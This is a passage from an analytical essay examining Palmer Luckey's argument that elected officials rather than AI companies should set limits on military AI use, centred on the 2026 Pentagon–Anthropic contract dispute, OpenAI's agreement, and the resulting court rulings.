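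The claim is consistent with the order of events. Zuckerberg told Tablet magazine in August 2024 that Luckey's work at Anduril was important for national security and that he hoped they could work together again. Three months later, Meta opened Llama to the military and listed Anduril among the partners. The two companies were therefore in contact well before they announced the headsets, and Luckey could have made his case in private. But Meta also opened Llama to many other contractors, which suggests that it wanted military customers generally.

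Meta's leaders gave other reasons. Clegg had talked about American leadership and open-source standards. In the 2025 announcement, Zuckerberg said Meta had spent a decade building AI and augmented reality and was proud to bring them to American servicemembers, according to The American Bazaar (2025). Executives seldom credit a former colleague with changing their minds, so their silence about Luckey is weak evidence that he didn't influence them. Meta's long and costly investment in headsets is a better clue to its motives, since it gave the company a strong reason to look for new buyers regardless of what Luckey said.

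The claim is weaker for OpenAI, which dropped its military ban eleven months before announcing its deal with Anduril. It is strongest for the headsets. Luckey had included displays for soldiers in Anduril's original pitch to investors, spent hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's money on them, and secured the lead role in the Army's program in April 2025, about seven weeks before the Meta announcement.

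## Luckey's argument that elected officials, not companies, should set the limits

In early 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over two restrictions in the company's contract, Luckey set out his view of who may restrict military AI. He took the Pentagon's side and would have reacted more forcefully than it did.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. These terms let the military use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by the supplier. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply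 Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the company was willing to continue under the existing contract or to let the Pentagon end it.

Pentagon officials had threatened to cancel the contract, declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Cold War-era Defense Production Act to use Claude more widely without the company's consent. Amodei replied that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the military had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, but that neither he nor other officials explained what they did want to do. In public, at least, the two sides were arguing about who should write the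 rule, not about any particular operation.

President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national-security systems. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

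### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27. It accepted "all lawful purposes", but *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI keeps the models on its own cloud deployment, runs its own safety filters, assigns cleared staff to the work and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It also opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

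The clause on autonomous weapons relies on existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so relaxing them later would not loosen the contract. The published wording gives a date for the Pentagon's 2023 directive in the passage on testing, but the sentence about human control mentions "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date, so the protection looks weaker on paper than OpenAI describes.

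The surveillance terms are stronger. On March 2 the two sides added language that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. American agencies have bought such data without warrants, so the ban goes further than a promise to obey the law. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The Pentagon negotiated these terms with a competitor of Anthropic within a week of telling Anthropic that no company could dictate terms.

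### Who decides, and who interprets

Luckey bases his argument on civilian control of the military. Soldiers answer to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, and soldiers who break the laws elected officials pass can face court-martial. He made his fullest case in SpyCast's *Palmer Luckey on the Next Generation of Intelligence* (2026), where he argued that a company that adds its own policy to this system takes power that belongs to the public. He called the result a "corporatocracy" in a New York Post interview quoted in Angelo's *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (2026).

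Luckey is right that elected officials, not companies, should order attacks. But a supplier that withholds a use of its product has not ordered anything, and sellers often turn down contract terms. Luckey partly accepts this, since he told SpyCast that companies with such principles should not work with the military. But a company that stays away withholds every use of its model, while Anthropic withheld two. It is hard to see why withholding every use respects democracy if withholding two does not. Luckey also seems uncomfortable with companies staying away entirely. Talking to the Post about Google's exit from Project Maven, he warned of executives having "more foreign policy power than the president".

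Luckey's appeal to elected officials also doesn't match what happened in 2026. Hegseth, an appointee, demanded "any lawful use" by directive, not under a new law from Congress. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so in that area "lawful" depends heavily on the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite. Surveillance law is older than software that can read millions of purchased records and assemble a profile of each person. Voters can remove the president Hegseth answers to, as Luckey could reply, but they can't easily punish a classified use they never hear about. His principle is a better argument for Congress to legislate than for everyone to accept whatever the Pentagon currently permits.

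Luckey also argues that applying simple rules requires hard judgments. In a post on X after Anthropic's refusal, he wrote that "seemingly innocuous terms", such as a ban on targeting civilians, are "actually moral minefields", according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People*. Someone has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and he raised the same problem about "autonomous" and "defensive". He thinks companies will bring their own values to these decisions. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), he complained that Anthropic, in its published constitution for Claude, told the model not to give undue weight to Western perspectives.

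Anthropic's exception for base-defense lasers and its drone-swarm proposal give Luckey's argument some support, since both show that "fully autonomous" needed interpreting. But laws need interpreting too, and so does "any lawful use", which leaves the Pentagon's lawyers to decide what is lawful, usually in secret. Contracts normally handle ambiguity by defining their terms and naming someone to settle disputes. The laser exception suggests that the two sides could resolve ambiguities case by case, at least while they were still talking.

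### The missile company

In the same post, Luckey imagined a missile company that bans using its missiles against innocent civilians and can cut off the military if elected leaders break the rule. He used the example to argue that such terms would be harmful, even though they sound harmless.

Suppose the air force plans to bomb a drone factory at night with 30 workers inside. Under the law of war the workers are civilians, but the factory is a lawful target, and the commander must judge whether the expected deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A lawyer would say the strike targets the factory, but the missile company's executives might say it targets the workers. To decide, the executives would need to know what the factory makes, how many people are there and whether another plan would kill fewer, and most of that is classified. If the military refuses to tell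 them, they can threaten to disable the missiles. An enemy who knows the company sets limits may also gamble that it will stop the attack.

This is a good argument against giving a supplier an off switch, but a much weaker one against the rule itself. If the missile company could only sue or refuse the next order, it couldn't stop an operation, and the promise would still have some value. Anthropic says it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and denies wanting a veto over operations.

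Luckey would probably reply that AI models differ from missiles because the supplier keeps changing them after the sale. That is correct, and it is the best reason to worry about Anthropic in particular, but it also applies to Anduril. Luckey told SpyCast that his company can send updates to equipment in the field every night, which he presented as an advantage over competitors. The Pentagon is exposed when it depends on any supplier that can alter its product, and a chief executive's belief in civilian control offers little protection if the next chief executive disagrees.

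The Pentagon described one episode that fit Luckey's fear. In the memorandum behind the designation, Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Asking about an operation is far short of interfering with it, and nobody has reported that Claude stopped working.

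OpenAI's safeguards give it similar access. Its staff work alongside the users, and its filters let it check for itself whether the military has crossed a red line. If the objection to Anthropic was that enforcement gives a company information and leverage, the Pentagon let OpenAI have a good deal of both.

### Deterrence and the patchwork

Luckey also argues that American threats are weaker if AI companies can cut off the military's access to their technology. If a president told a foreign leader to concede or face attack, the leader could answer that Amodei and Google's Sergey Brin have promised not to allow it. Pentagon leaders did fear losing access to Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that they had realized how indispensable Anthropic was to them.

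But a foreign leader deciding whether to back down will look mainly at the aircraft and missiles nearby, which still work without a language model, though planning may be slower. The cutoff matters much only if the military relies on one model and can't replace it quickly. The usual solution is a second supplier and a long notice period. The Pentagon already had contracts with several AI companies, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another. In March, the Pentagon was still using Claude within Anthropic's terms and was prepared to extend the phaseout beyond six months for sensitive operations, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*. Officials would have had good reason to move faster if they had expected a sudden shutdown.

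The patchwork argument is more practical. Luckey told Axios that if five suppliers each have their own rules, planners must check every operation against five sets of limits. This would be a real burden, especially when one system combines several companies' models. Commanders of military coalitions face a similar problem, because they must plan around the restrictions that allied governments often place on their own troops.

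Granting OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer all AI companies the same terms would remove most of the problem of differing supplier rules while keeping some limits. A law would do this better. The differences are therefore a reason to agree on common rules, and having no supplier rules at all is only one way to do that.

Luckey conceded in the Axios interview that somebody "probably could have gotten something equivalent to those policies" by negotiating in the right way and not annoying the wrong people. He may be right about how the talks failed, but if equivalent limits would have been acceptable from a more tactful company, the limits themselves can't be an intolerable threat to democracy.

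### Anthropic's doubts about its own product

One of Anthropic's arguments is that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which isn't a claim about political authority. A missile maker isn't making foreign policy when it warns its customer not to fire at targets beyond 100 kilometers, and it would be irresponsible not to give the warning.

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven, agreed with the warning. He called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", O'Brien reported. Luckey made a related point when the Hoover interviewer quoted Henry Kissinger's fear of unpredictable AI fighter planes. He answered that Kissinger was probably thinking of language models, which hallucinate, and that the AI in a fighter jet is "radically different". If they are right, the military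 would lose rather little for now by keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

The reliability argument addresses only part of the dispute. A customer warned about a model's reliability could still run its own tests and decide to take the risk, but Anthropic wanted a prohibition. The argument also doesn't apply to surveillance, which Anthropic opposes as a violation of fundamental rights no matter how well the model works.

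### Refusing a supplier and blacklisting one

Luckey argues that the Pentagon may refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. Few people dispute this, and Anthropic had offered to leave. He also argues that the Pentagon may blacklist the company, which affects its sales to other businesses too.

His premises support the first claim much better than the second. If the danger is an off switch or a patchwork of rules, the Pentagon can avoid it by not using the product. Sasha Ingber, SpyCast's host, raised this with Luckey and said the designation treated Anthropic like Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Luckey said he strongly disagreed, then repeated that companies unwilling to trust the chain of command shouldn't work with the military. His answer supports parting ways, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its civilian customers.

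Luckey has also hinted at a stronger claim about the government's power over companies. Gizmodo reported that he cited President Truman's seizure of the railroads as an example of that power. Truman is an awkward precedent because elected leaders are also subject to limits they did not set. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress.

### What the courts decided

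Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. The rulings favor opposite sides but do not formally contradict each other.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, with a narrower definition of the risk | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with a broader one |
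| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's views | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). "The record is slim," she wrote of the government's evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

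The D.C. Circuit case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that a person may manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version. The Pentagon could not avoid such changes by keeping an old version forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" a change that would stop Claude from performing national-security work.

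Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought Congress meant secret and hostile acts, not a supplier openly enforcing restrictions on its product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's ruling supports Luckey on the danger of depending on a supplier that can change its model. The majority decided only whether this law let Hegseth act as he did, not whether companies ought to set limits. The ruling also makes Luckey's advice to stay out of military work harder to follow. A company can safely refuse before its first sale, but Anthropic was already in the Pentagon's systems when it was asked to accept new terms, and the majority found that openly refusing them was enough to justify the designation.

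The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, called the ruling "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling lets contractors use it elsewhere.

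### Luckey's own interests

Luckey makes money from the position he defends. Anduril sells weapons with increasing autonomy, and its business would be easier if the companies that supply its AI placed no limits on those weapons. Luckey told the Hoover Institution, "I'm the guy making billions of dollars," and advised the audience not to trust him but to ask the people in the military who use these weapons. His interest is no reason to reject the argument, which should be judged on its premises. He also has a business reason to oppose it, since a government that can blacklist a supplier over a contract dispute could someday do the same to Anduril.

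His government role creates a more direct conflict. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future battlefields and weapons led by Luckey, Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, the former speaker of the House. Hegseth said it was "not about developing new strategies or new policies" but about identifying the "capabilities we must master" (Terrill, 2026, *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*). The project therefore lets Luckey help decide what the military should want, though it does not put him in charge of rules for AI suppliers. Its scope begins with "subterranean depths" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America’s future wars*), and in May Luckey had mentioned underground warfare among Anduril's lines of business. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Best Minds'?* (2026) objected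 to "a board loaded with defense contractors". The appointment came six months after the Anthropic interviews, so it can't explain what he said in them, but it weakens his claim that corporate executives should keep out of such decisions.

Luckey has also applied the principle unevenly. In March he told the Post that the government decides whom he may sell to. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on November 18, he wanted Jensen Huang back as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, despite questions about how much Huang knew of suspected chip smuggling to China. Luckey answered that any smuggling went against the Chinese government's wishes, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Palmer Luckey Says Jensen Huang Was Fighting China by Helping China, Actually*. Even if he is right about China, the American government sets export controls, and by his own argument an executive should not second-guess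 them.
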